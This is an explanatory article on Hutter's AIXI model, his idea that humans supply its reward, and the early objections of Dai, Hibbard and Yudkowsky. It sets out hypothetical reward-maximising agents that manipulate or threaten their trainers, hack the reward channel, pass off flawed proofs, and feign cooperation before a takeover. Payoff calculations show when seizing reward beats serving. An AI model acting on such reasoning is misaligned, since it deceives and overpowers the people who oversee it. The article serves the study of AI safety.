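# Hutter's proposal to let a human supply AIXI's reward, and its early critics

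## How AIXI works and where its reward comes from

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then at the research institute IDSIA near Lugano, introduced it in 2000. The model combines sequential decision theory, which describes how to choose actions when the odds are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which describes how to make predictions when the odds are unknown. The agent starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, can learn any environment that a computer could simulate, and acts to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the agent receives from outside, as in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from such numbers by trial and error.

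Hutter expected humans to supply the reward and so teach the agent what is good and bad. Critics answered that a capable enough agent would take control of the reward, or of the person giving it, instead of doing what that person wanted. Daniel Dewey argued this in 2011, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did so between 2012 and 2014. Much of the dispute is about what belongs to the environment in the model and what exactly the agent adds up.

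### The agent and its environment

The model divides the world into an agent and its environment, which is everything else. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, treated both as Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. The agent writes its actions on one tape, which the environment reads, and the environment writes its replies on another, which the agent reads. Each machine also has a private tape for its own calculations.

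The agent and the environment take turns, and each round is called a cycle. In cycle *k* the agent writes an action, such as moving a limb. The environment reads the action and writes back a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. The agent reads the percept, and cycle *k*+1 begins. The record of all actions and percepts so far is called the history, and both the agent and the environment can use all of it. Rewards can therefore come late. For example, an agent learning chess might receive 0 after every move and 1 only at the end of a game it has won.

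In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) imagined an agent whose percepts are the size of video images, with perhaps a single bit of reward. The agent would live for about 2<sup>32</sup> cycles, but there would be 2<sup>65536</sup> possible pairs of action and percept, so it would hardly ever meet the same situation twice and would have to generalise.

### The universal prior

AIXI starts with no information about which environment it faces. It considers every program that could act as the environment by taking in actions and outputting percepts. Each program is a string of bits that runs on one fixed universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program. A program that is n bits long gets a weight of 2^-n, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one.

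This assignment of weights is the universal prior. It is Solomonoff's version of Ockham's razor, which excludes no candidate at the start but gives more weight to simpler ones. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI learns by discarding programs whose output conflicts with the history, while the remaining programs keep their weights. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture*, Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu compare this to an idealised scientist who starts with every possible theory and strikes out the refuted ones. In any computable environment, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities. But Hutter pointed out that this is guaranteed only for the actions the agent takes, and its predictions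 about other actions may stay wrong.

The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. This choice can matter a good deal, although the difference in length never exceeds a constant and Hutter counted it among the unimportant details in 2003. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Meulemans and colleagues, describes an extreme case that Jan Leike and Hutter constructed, the "dogmatic prior". This prior puts so much weight on an environment where departing from some arbitrary policy brings zero reward forever that the agent has every reason to stick to that policy.

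### The action rule

In the notation of 2012, AIXI's choice in cycle *k* is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $a_k$, $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the action, observation and reward of cycle *k*, the current one.
- $m$ is the horizon, the last cycle whose reward the agent counts.
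- $q$ is a candidate environment program and $\ell(q)$ its length in bits.
- $U$ is the universal machine, and $U(q, a_1\ldots a_m)$ is the string of percepts it prints when it runs $q$ on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$.
- The sum on the far right adds up the weights of all programs that print exactly the percepts in question. The percepts before cycle *k* are those the agent has really received, so any program at odds with the history contributes nothing.
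- The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the horizon along one possible future.
- Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ runs over every percept that might come back in that cycle, and each $\max_a$ takes the best action open to the agent at that point. The leading $\arg\max$ picks out the action itself instead of its value.

The maximisations and sums alternate because the agent's actions and percepts alternate. When the agent acts in cycle *k*+1, it has already read the percept of cycle *k*, so its choice can depend on that percept. A rule that did all the maximising first would commit the agent to one fixed sequence of actions. Chess programs search a game tree in much the same way, except that they assume the opponent's best reply, while AIXI takes a weighted average over possible replies.

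### A case with two programs

Suppose the agent can go left or right, observations are blank, and only two programs are in play.

| Program | Length | Weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 4/32 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 4 |

Let the horizon be the first cycle. Left scores 4/32 × 1 plus 1/32 × 1, which is 5/32. Right scores 4/32 × 0 plus 1/32 × 4, which is 4/32. The agent goes left. (Dividing by the total weight of 5/32 turns the scores into expected rewards of 1 and 0.8. The rule skips this step because it never changes which action wins.)

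Now suppose the horizon is the second cycle. Going left first brings a reward of 1 under both programs, so it rules out neither, and the agent faces the same choice again in the second cycle. The best score is 5/32 in each cycle, or 10/32 in total. Going right first reveals which program is true. If A is true, the reward is 0, and the agent then goes left for a reward of 1, which contributes 4/32 × 1. If B is true, the reward is 4, and the agent goes right again for another 4, which contributes 1/32 × 8. The total is 12/32, which is more than 10/32, so the agent goes right first.

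Suppose the agent goes right first and receives a reward of 4. This rules out program A, which began with four times the weight of program B, and the agent chooses "right" from then on. A reward of 0 would have ruled out B instead, and the agent would have gone left from then on. Going left first would have brought a reward of 1 under either program, so the weights would have stayed at four to one.

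The agent tried the less promising action because the information was worth more than the reward it gave up. It needed no separate instruction to explore. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also point this out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote. In the full model, infinitely many programs are consistent with any history, including some that behave like A for a thousand cycles and then switch. Those programs get less weight because the instructions for the switch take extra bits.

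A wrong first move here sets the agent back one cycle, but in Hutter's HeavenHell example the agent can never recover from it. There are two possible environments. In each, one of two first actions leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever, but the outcomes are swapped between the environments. Whatever an agent does first, it fails completely in one of them. So although AIXI achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments under the universal prior, it may still do badly in a particular one.

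### The horizon

Hutter remarked that an agent with a horizon of one cycle would play chess very badly, because the reward comes only at the end of the game. He considered the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. A designer can set it to the agent's lifetime, if that is known, or shrink later rewards by a discount factor so that distant ones hardly count.

Removing the horizon altogether can leave an agent with no reward, as an example of Hutter's shows. An agent that works √*l* days in a row for no reward earns *l* days of holiday, each worth 1. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 days of holiday, for a reward of 100. Alternating two days of work with four of holiday would bring only about 73. With an unlimited lifetime, the agent can always earn more holiday by working one more day first, so it works for ever and never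 takes any. A long but finite horizon favours any course of action with early drawbacks and lasting benefits.

### Reward as an input

The bracket in the action rule adds up numbers that arrive on the part of the input tape called the reward channel. In the model, everything that determines these numbers belongs to the environment, including the trainer, who is the human judging the agent's behaviour, and any button and wiring the trainer uses. A designer could instead build a scoring rule into the agent, an alternative Dewey discussed in 2011, but AIXI has none beyond the sum of rewards received.

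In the case above, program B might describe either a trainer who likes to see the agent go right or a faulty cable that delivers a 4 whenever the agent bumps into it on the right. The history and the calculation would be the same. The trainer's judgement enters the formula only through the numbers it produces, and the trainer is another part of the environment that the agent predicts and affects. If the surviving programs predict that treating the trainer in some way will lead to more reward before the horizon, the formula counts that reward just as it counts reward for good work.

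In 2012, Hutter gave the example of Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO with AIXI as its brain. The robot observes through a camera and a microphone, and its reward combines its own "well-being", such as battery level, with reward and punishment from teachers. Hutter wanted several questions answered before anyone released such a robot, including whether it would take drugs, by which he meant "hacking the reward system". This is usually called wireheading.

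Wireheading means getting reward by acting on the reward channel or its source instead of doing the intended task. A robot would be wireheading if it pressed its own reward button or frightened its trainer into pressing it.

### What the agent leaves out of its model

Hutter describes the private tapes of the agent and the environment as "mutually inaccessible". The environment can neither read nor alter the agent's working, and the agent can only infer the environment's working from percepts. Every program that AIXI considers therefore represents a world outside the agent, and none can represent someone opening the agent up and changing its action rule. The robot's destruction could appear only as a series of percepts, such as blank images with zero reward, while the agent went on choosing actions up to the horizon.

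It matters for the later debate that AIXI's reward comes from the environment, which the agent can act on, while nothing in the model can change the rule that adds up the reward.

A second obstacle is that AIXI is not computable but all its candidate environments are, so none of them can contain an exact copy of it. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI cannot treat itself as part of its environment or reason about other AIXI agents there. They credit *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with an extension that addresses both problems by letting the agent reason about environments that contain other universal agents.

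### Why an uncomputable agent is still useful

Nobody can run AIXI. Choosing its actions requires knowing which programs print a given string of percepts, but some programs run forever without printing anything further, and no general method can detect them all. In 2012 Hutter still described AIXI as "limit-computable", meaning that some algorithm produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI does not meet even this standard, but that a version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward does. Small-scale approximations can be run, and one learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

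AIXI's lack of an implementation matters less for an argument about ideal reward maximisers than it would for an engineer. When a real system behaves badly, one can often suppose that a more capable version would have understood its task better. Bad behaviour by AIXI could not be explained this way, because no agent can expect more reward under the same prior. AIXI is also defined completely enough that one can try to prove claims about its behaviour, which Hutter gave as a reason for using it to study social questions about superintelligent machines.

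The same abstraction limits how far such arguments apply. Genewein and colleagues call AIXI the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but they also see a significant gap between the theory and current practice and doubt that the theory has been a main driver of modern AI.

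## Hutter's suggestion that humans give the reward, 2000–2007

Hutter first suggested that people supply AIXI's reward in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the report that introduced the model. He wrote that animals and humans have the biological goal of surviving and spreading, while AI systems should have the goal of being useful to humans. But except in special cases, nobody knows in advance what environment a system will operate in or what its utility function is, meaning the rule for scoring how well things have gone.

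Hutter claimed that his theory "formally" solves both problems, but not that anyone could build the system. He explained in a footnote that he meant a rigorous mathematical definition that specifies the answer uniquely.

### How rewards replace a written goal

The designer of a chess program can write down its goal because the rules of chess define a win, but nobody can define "be useful to humans" that way. Hutter's model gets around this by giving every agent the same goal of maximising the sum of its rewards (which he called "credits" in 2000). The humans are part of the agent's environment and their wishes affect which actions they reward, so what they want becomes a fact about that environment. AIXI can then learn what people want from it in the same way it learns other unknown facts about its environment.

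Hutter used paintings as an example of a goal that nobody can program. If the task is to find the shortest route through a set of towns, the designer has a formula for the length of a route. The cost of producing a car is harder to calculate, but a reasonable model of it often exists. A formula for how much a particular person likes a painting would require scanning the person's brain, so the most a designer can get is the person's verdict on each painting the agent presents.

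Suppose the person likes blue paintings, and the agent is considering three programs: one rewards blue paintings, one rewards large paintings and one rewards every painting. The agent shows a large blue painting and receives a reward of 1, which fits all three programs. A small blue painting also receives 1, which rules out the program that rewards large paintings. A small red painting receives 0, which leaves only the program that rewards blue paintings. The person never had to describe this preference and may not have been aware of it. But the rewards reveal only preferences that the paintings tested. If the person dislikes blue portraits and the agent has shown only landscapes, the rewards won't reveal that dislike.

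The agent therefore has to experiment on the person, for the same reason that it tried the less promising action in the two-program example. Hutter noted that an agent looking only one cycle ahead could settle forever on the first painting that scored better than average.

Observations cannot take the place of rewards here. Suppose the person scores every painting, but the agent receives the scores only as observations and gets a single reward at the end, which depends on the last score. An agent designed for this task would know that the reward depends on the score, but AIXI would not. It would have no reason to prefer a good score to a bad one, because nothing in its history links the scores to reward. Hutter pointed out this pitfall himself. AIXI could learn the connection only by going through many such tasks, each ending in one informative reward.

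### Why only the agent receives a reward

Hutter suggested that humans give the reward when he explained why, in his mathematics, only the agent receives one. His definitions of the agent and the environment mirror each other until a reward is added to the agent's input. He justified this asymmetry on the grounds that humans will eventually be the environment with which the system communicates, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

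He added that this one-way arrangement does not prevent the system from becoming more intelligent than its environment. The humans can learn too, since they are free to treat part of the agent's output as a reward for themselves. The only difference, he wrote, is that the agent has to learn. Hutter thus expected people to dictate to a system that might become more intelligent than they are, but he did not discuss whether they would still be able to.

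Hutter allowed for a "non-perfect human", whose mistakes he treated as noise, along with the effects of chaos and quantum mechanics. This works for random mistakes. If a trainer presses the wrong button one time in twenty, the agent can still learn which button the trainer usually presses. But the formula contains only the rewards the trainer gives, with no term for the rewards the trainer should have given, so the agent also learns from consistent mistakes. If the trainer always overrates confident answers, the agent learns that confident answers earn reward and gives more of them.

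### Side effects in games

The report's section on games includes cases where the reward has to cover more than the designer might first think of. A robot arm that plays chess can make illegal moves, move the wrong piece or knock pieces over. Hutter's remedy was to count every illegal move as a loss that ends the game. This is simple, but someone has to think of it, because an agent that starts with no information has no reason to follow the rules until breaking them reduces its reward.

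The other case concerns the length of games. If the agent plays a fixed number of games, their length doesn't affect its total reward. If it plays a fixed number of moves, a strong player gains by keeping games short to win more of them, and a weak player gains by dragging them out. Hutter noted that the strong player might even prefer a quick draw to a long win. For example, if an agent usually wins in 20 moves but would need another 60 to win its current game, a draw earns nothing but frees enough moves for about three wins. A trainer who wanted the agent to win its games would be surprised to see it offer a draw from a winning position, although the agent would be maximising its total reward, as it was built to do.

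### Rewarding half of the outputs

Hutter wrote very little about how to train the agent. He considered training not specific to his model and thought a serious discussion of it would be out of place. He advised starting with simple tasks and giving a positive reward for about half of the outputs. In the section on games, he added that the standard for a good move should change with the agent's experience, so that about half of its moves continue to count as good and half as bad.

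The reason he gave was that this maximises the information in the reward. A reward that the agent can predict adds nothing to what it knows. If a trainer rewards a share *p* of the outputs and the agent cannot yet tell which ones will earn a reward, each yes or no carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. At 50%, this is exactly 1 bit. At 99%, a "yes" is so likely that it carries only about 0.01 bits. A "no" carries 6.6 bits but arrives once in a hundred cycles, and the average comes to 0.08 bits. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of rewards that could convey a preference that takes 1,000 bits to describe.

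| Share of outputs rewarded | Information per reward | Rewards needed for 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1,000 |
| 75% or 25% | 0.81 bits | about 1,230 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.47 bits | about 2,130 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.08 bits | about 12,400 |

The formula gives the same value for 1% as for 99%, which explains the advice to begin with simple tasks. A beginner fails at almost every hard task, and a long run of zeros is as uninformative as a long run of ones. In chess, if wins, losses and draws were equally common, each result would carry about 1.6 bits, and the number of games needed to learn chess would be at least of the order of the number of bits needed to describe it. But a beginner loses nearly every game, so each result carries far less information. Hutter concluded that the agent would need rewards during the game to learn even noughts and crosses in a realistic time.

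The calculation leaves out which half of the outputs the trainer rewards. A trainer who tossed a coin would also reward half of them, and each result would still carry 1 bit, but none of that information would be about the task. The trainer has to reward the better half, as Hutter's remarks about good and bad moves imply.

Hutter did not mention that if the standard rises with the agent's skill, the agent will receive a reward in only about half of its cycles, however good its work becomes. Any method of obtaining a reward in every cycle would bring it about twice as much.

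### Learning from a teacher's examples

Teaching by reward alone is slow, even at the ideal rate. A trainer who judged one output every second without a break would need 136 years to cover the agent's lifetime of about 2<sup>32</sup> cycles. The report therefore includes a section on supervised learning, in which a teacher shows the learner correct examples instead of only judging its attempts. Hutter compared this to pointing at a tree and telling a child "this is a tree", then later pointing at another tree and asking what it is.

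In his version, the agent observes either a complete pair, such as an object and its colour, or an object with a question mark where the colour should be. It answers in the next cycle and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The designer does not add any special mechanism for learning from examples. AIXI works out how to use them in two steps:

1. The agent learns to predict its observations. The shortest programs that print a long series of correct pairs have to contain the rule that connects objects to colours in some form. These programs gain most of the weight, whatever rewards the agent receives in the meantime.
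2. The agent learns that answering a question correctly earns a reward. This takes only a short addition to a program that already contains the rule: take the object from the question, look up its colour and compare the answer with it. The length of this addition does not depend on how complicated the rule is.

The rewards therefore have to convey only a small, fixed amount of information. Without examples, they would have to convey the whole rule.

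A vocabulary test illustrates the difference. Suppose an agent must learn the translations of 1,000 words, each with 1,024 possible translations and no pattern among them. If the agent receives only a yes or no for each guess, it needs about 512 guesses for an average word and about 512,000 for the whole list. With examples, the teacher can show all the pairs in 1,000 cycles and then needs a few rewarded questions to teach the agent that it should answer. A more intelligent agent would still have to guess if it received only a yes or no. Hutter showed that if exactly one of *N* possible outputs is correct, for any agent there is a case in which its first *N* − 1 attempts all fail.

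The reward gives the agent its reason to answer correctly. If the teacher rewarded wrong answers, the agent would learn the vocabulary from the same examples and use it to avoid the right translations. The examples inform the agent about the world, including what its teacher considers true, but do not give it a goal. Hutter made a similar point about background knowledge in general. A trainer can present it in any format in the first few cycles, and the agent will learn to interpret it as long as it is simple to interpret. The agent will then use this knowledge to collect more reward, whatever the trainer intended.

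Hutter presented the argument about examples as motivation and did not prove it. He assumed that the teacher draws the examples independently and never gives a wrong one, and that the agent's actions do not interfere with how the programs encode the rule. The conclusion is plausible under these assumptions, but he gave no figure for how many cycles the learning would take.

### The later versions

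Hutter revised the report as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, dated January 2003. According to Hutter's web page for the article, its earlier title was "A Gentle Introduction to The Universal Algorithmic Agent AIXI", and it appeared in 2007 as a chapter of the book *Artificial General Intelligence*. Much of the chapter was therefore already several years old when the book came out.

The wording of the passage about humans as the environment barely changed. "Credit" became "reward" and "system" became "agent", but the passage still describes humans who want to dictate what is good and wrong, and an agent that may become more intelligent than they are. The introduction also kept the statement that AI systems should be useful to humans and that their utility function is usually unknown.

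Hutter changed the way he introduced the theory. He now argued that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play chess perfectly, but not to drive a car or survive in nature, because even defining these problems properly is a challenge. He suggested AIXI as a mathematical definition of the whole AI problem. He also added some remarks on mortal agents with bodies to the closing discussion.

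Hutter referred readers to his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* for proofs and finer points. It came out in October 2004 with a copyright date of 2005. In slides with the same title, he described the aim as finding a mathematical, rather than computational, definition of general intelligence.

### A safety plan or a remark about the model

In his 2000 report, Hutter expected humans to provide AIXI's reward, reasoning that they want to decide what counts as good. This amounts to a proposal for giving an agent a goal that nobody can write down. Later critics often treat the human trainer as Hutter's plan for controlling AIXI, a reading the report supports only in part.

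Hutter did not present human-given reward as a way to keep a powerful agent safe. The sentence about humans explains why one of two otherwise similar machines receives a reward, and the training advice is about how fast the agent learns. The section "The big questions" discusses non-computable physics, the knowledge evolution may have stored in human genes, and consciousness, but it does not mention control. The report also does not discuss the possibility that the agent might manipulate its teachers, which Hutter raised in later work.

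It comes closest to discussing human control in a remark about the horizon. Hutter observed that how long people are willing to run a system often depends on the quality of its outputs. He took this as a reason to count early rewards more than late ones, but did not discuss whether the agent might try to prevent people from switching it off.

The mathematics does not depend on a human trainer. In the chess example the reward can come from the result of the game, and the action rule would be the same if an automatic scoring device replaced the trainer. It would therefore be unfair to criticise the report as a failed safety plan, but the critics' main argument does not depend on its being one. Their premises are that people supply the reward from within the environment and that the agent may become more intelligent than they are. Hutter stated both in the same paragraph.

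## First warnings that the agent would control its trainer, 2002–2010

Hutter discussed agents manipulating their trainers in a short passage headed "Mortal embodied agents", which appears on pages 238–239 of his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* and again in the article *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The article's title page is dated January 2003, but the text cites works from 2004, so Hutter may have written the passage later. A reader had sent him a related objection in April 2002.

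### Hutter's own warning

Most of Hutter's examples until then had been agents without bodies, such as predictors and gamblers. A robot also has to keep itself running. If a trainer rewards it for doing a task well, it loses reward when its parts fail, so it has a reason to maintain itself even if nobody rewards maintenance. But Hutter noted that in practice a robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stop for good, with zero reward from then on and no chance to learn from the mistake. He concluded that such a robot needs built-in abilities, just as animals have reflexes, internal rewards tied to the condition of their organs, and a protected childhood.

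Hutter wrote that a sufficiently intelligent agent rewarded by people may increase its reward by manipulating its teachers psychologically or threatening them. He called this "a general sociological problem" that successful AI will cause and that isn't specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to humans can manipulate them. Where there are no humans to manipulate, AIXI may "directly hack into its reward feedback". But Hutter thought it would probably resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long term. He compared this to the way most people avoid hard drugs.

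Hutter was right that any superior intelligence could manipulate people, but its goal determines whether it has a reason to. AIXI would have one because it counts every reward it receives, including those it has not earned, whereas an agent whose goal was to do the task properly would gain nothing from unearned approval. The problem therefore applies generally to agents that maximise a reward from people, but not necessarily to every intelligent agent.

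Hutter's comparison with drugs was also limited to the case with no humans for the agent to manipulate. His example was a reward that serves survival, such as a signal from the robot's battery. A robot that replaced this signal with a constant high reading might let the battery run down. He gave no reason to expect AIXI to refrain from manipulating or threatening a trainer. A robot with a frightened trainer may even be more likely to survive than one whose trainer feels free to switch it off.

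Even the robot with the false battery signal would have a reason to keep charging, since a flat battery would end the false reward too. It could no longer learn the battery level from the signal, but it could still read the level from its observations if they included it. Drugs are dangerous to people partly because they impair judgement, but AIXI would plan just as well after hacking its reward as before, because in Hutter's model nothing in the environment can reach the agent's private tape.

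### Serving or seizing

A simple example tests the claim about survival. Suppose honest service earns the agent 0.7 per cycle. Seizing control of the reward takes 50 cycles, during which the agent earns nothing, and then brings 1 per cycle. With *n* cycles left before the horizon, serving brings 0.7*n* and seizing brings *n* − 50. Seizing is better when

$$n-50>0.7n,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n>\frac{50}{0.3}\approx 167.$$

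An agent that maximizes its total reward will serve its trainer when it has little time left, but seize control of the reward when it has more. For example, with 100 cycles left, it would earn 70 by serving and 50 by seizing control. With 1,000 cycles left, it would earn 700 by serving and 950 by seizing control.

If seizing is dangerous and cuts the agent's remaining life from 1,000 cycles to 600, it brings a reward of only 550, so the agent serves. Hutter had this case in mind, but the danger has to be large. Seizing remains the better choice as long as the agent can expect to live for more than 750 cycles. If the danger is instead that the attempt fails and the agent never receives another reward, the agent will accept a risk of up to 26%.

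The agent can also look for a safer method. The table adds one that takes 200 cycles but does not shorten its life.

| Course of action | Cycles without reward | Cycles with reward | Reward per cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | 0 | 1,000 | 0.7 | 700 |
| Seize quickly, at no risk | 50 | 950 | 1 | 950 |
| Seize quickly, life cut to 600 cycles | 50 | 550 | 1 | 550 |
| Seize slowly and safely | 200 | 800 | 1 | 800 |

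Because the agent wants to survive, it seizes the reward carefully, choosing the slow method if the quick one is dangerous. It would go on serving its trainer only if every available method were too dangerous or too slow, and Hutter did not argue that they all would be.

Hutter advised rewarding about half of the outputs, so a reward of 0.7 per cycle is generous. At 0.5 per cycle, seizing control brings the agent more reward than serving whenever more than 100 cycles remain. A trainer could remove the incentive by giving the full reward in every cycle, since serving would then bring 1,000 and seizing control at most 950, but the agent would learn nothing from a reward that never varies.

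The argument from survival also depends on where the designer puts the zero of the reward scale. Hutter treated death as zero reward from then on. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from every reward the agent receives while running, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0. This changes nothing if all courses of action last equally long, because each loses the same amount, but it matters if the agent can die. Serving for 1,000 cycles now brings −300. The quick seizure brings −1 in each of the first 50 cycles and 0 afterwards, a total of −50 whether the agent lives for 600 cycles or 1,000. The agent therefore chooses the dangerous method that it avoided on the old scale, although immediate death, which brings 0, would be better still.

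Finally, the agent has to know that seizing the reward is dangerous. The robot with the flat battery could not learn this kind of fact by trial and error, because it would not survive the mistake. It would have to infer the danger from other evidence, such as the fate of other robots or a warning from its trainer. An agent that starts with no information may try something fatal before it has any such evidence.

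### A trainer less intelligent than the agent

On 24 April 2002, Hutter invited the members of a mailing list to discuss his 2000 report. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers* (2002). He pointed out that Hutter's model puts the agent's real goals into the environment, which then has to judge the agent's decisions. Unless the part that judges is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit that part's weaknesses and obtain rewards without achieving anything real. Assuming that the environment is intelligent enough would only move the problem elsewhere.

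Dai gave drug abusers as an example of such exploitation, whereas Hutter used people's avoidance of drugs to explain why AIXI would resist it. Some people abuse drugs and others avoid them, so the comparison with people cannot settle what AIXI would do.

Dai's objection applies even if the agent never threatens anyone or touches the reward button. Suppose a trainer controls the button and gives a reward of 1 for every mathematical proof she accepts, and one flawed proof in a thousand gets past her. If the agent's flawed proofs were a random sample, her mistakes would amount to the noise that Hutter allowed for. But an agent that could tell which flawed proofs she would accept could write only those. If a sound proof takes ten cycles to write and a convincing flawed one takes one, the agent earns ten times as much per cycle by deceiving her.

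Dai suggested moving the evaluation from the environment into the agent. The agent's objectives would then have to concern the internal state of the environment, not just what the agent observes. Otherwise, he argued, the model could not explain why people care about things they will never see, such as what happens after they die. He expected this to be very difficult because there was little theory about the internal states of programs in general.

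AIXI represents each candidate environment as a program, and its formula uses only the percepts that each program prints. Two programs might print the same percepts even though one simulates atoms and the other simulates people and rooms. A designer who wanted the agent to make the trainer's life go well would have to find the trainer inside each program, and nothing in the model indicates where to look.

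In 2004, Dai raised a further problem with built-in goals during a discussion of the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Dai warned that its designers might define its utility function carelessly, and said he didn't see how anyone could define one safely for a general AI. He said the Gödel machine had inherited this problem from AIXI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence who worked on what he called Friendly AI, replied in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity* (2004). He agreed that this was the whole problem of Friendly AI in brief, but thought it hardly fair to hold it against Schmidhuber unless Schmidhuber was planning to build the machine. The same defence would apply to Hutter, since nobody can run AIXI.

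### Human happiness as the reward

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed a different source of reward in his 2001 article *Super-Intelligent Machines*. He wanted to hard-wire such machines to recognize and value expressions of human happiness. The reward would then no longer depend on a trainer judging each piece of work, and the machine would have no reward button to seize.

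Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard's idea in a draft chapter on AI as a global risk, arguing that the machine might respond to pictures of smiling faces as if they were happy people. When Hibbard complained, Yudkowsky (2006) replied in *Re: Two draft papers* that any number of AI researchers had made similar mistakes and that he had singled out Hibbard because Hibbard had published the comment he quoted.

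In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Hibbard regarded reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of pursuing them, and noted that Hutter and Shane Legg used it too. He asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or of friendliness, and argued that the smiley example assumed a machine that was generally intelligent but absurdly bad at recognising people.

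Hibbard had a point about the example, since a better recogniser would not mistake a smiley for a person. But his own separation of motives from means still allows the failure he considered absurd, because the recogniser determines the reward and the rest of the machine plans how to obtain it. The planner could distinguish pictures from people and still produce pictures if the recogniser counts them. Improving the planner alone would make it better at finding such errors, as in Dai's objection. Even a recogniser that never misread an expression would reward a machine for drugging people to make them smile. A recogniser of actual happiness might avoid some of these cases, but its designers would first have to define happiness.

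According to Yudkowsky, Hibbard had answered an earlier objection to pure reinforcement by saying that the objection ignored "temporal credit assignment", the task of working out which earlier action led to a later reward. But better credit assignment would not solve the problem. In the example of serving and seizing, AIXI chooses to seize because it correctly attributes the extra reward to the 50 cycles it spent on the seizure.

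### The exchange on the AGI mailing list

In 2003, Yudkowsky debated on the AGI (artificial general intelligence) mailing list with Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI was useful in disputes about whether an AI design would fail, because nobody defending AIXI could appeal to some future feature that would prevent the failure.

Goertzel agreed that the morality of AI was a deep problem. But he was not convinced that developers needed a systematic theory of it before they proceeded, and he expected to learn more by experimenting with real systems. Yudkowsky replied that experiments might give no warning. He imagined a programmer who believes that morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI's intelligence will grow no faster than linearly. The programmer therefore builds a completely selfish AI. The story then runs as follows:

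1. The AI depends on the programmer for most of its information, and the programmer can punish it. Cooperation is in its interest, so it cooperates, as the programmer's theory predicts.
2. The AI becomes intelligent enough to see that the theory is wrong. It would gain more by turning humans into computing hardware than by trading with them.
3. The AI continues to present the programmer with the theory that he expects. It also offers to design a much better antibiotic if he lets it experiment with protein synthesis.
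4. A year later, the AI has converted the whole solar system into computing hardware.

At the first stage, the programmer's theory and the correct one predict the same behaviour, so he cannot tell which is true, however much good behaviour he sees. A trainer would face the same difficulty with an agent that earns 0.7 per cycle because it has not yet found a way to seize the reward. Its record would match that of an agent that would never seize it.

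Goertzel accepted that such a failure could happen, but he found nothing in Yudkowsky's writings that gave even a rough idea of its probability. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could prove the outcome formally because it depends on human mistakes. He added that every human error about AI morality he had met so far could lead to this type of failure. He may have been right, but he was relying on his own judgement about errors he had selected, and much of the theory behind his claim was unpublished. He framed the dispute as a question of what Goertzel should infer from an expert whose reasoning Goertzel could not yet check.

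Yudkowsky also asked whether Goertzel would count it as a "practice loss", and admit that he was not ready to build an AI more intelligent than humans, if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's approach would wipe out humanity when applied to AIXI. Goertzel replied that he had not thought very hard about AIXI, and that whatever he noticed about it in a few spare moments would reveal little about Novamente, which his team understood far better. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not thought very hard about AIXI either. He did not work out in this message what AIXI would do to its trainer. His story was about a selfish AI, but it partly applies to AIXI, which also cooperates only for as long as cooperation brings the most reward.

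Yudkowsky claimed to have found a different fault in AIXI itself. He said that humans easily solve a physically realisable task that AIXI-tl, Hutter's computable version with limits on program length and computing time, does not. He measured success purely by reward and said that the task had nothing to do with friendliness. His example was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Yudkowsky argued that the agent would defect even against an exact copy of itself because it would not recognise that both would make the same choice. Such a failure would count against AIXI's intelligence, but a trainer could not infer from it whether the agent would seize the reward.

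Before Yudkowsky revealed his example, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, guessed that it might involve mathematical statements like Kurt Gödel's, which are true but unprovable in a formal system if that system is consistent. An examiner would reward the agent for correctly saying which statements were true. Yudkowsky expected AIXI-tl to do well at this. He wrote that after losing reward for a wrong answer, it would eventually learn whatever procedure the examiner used to judge the statements.

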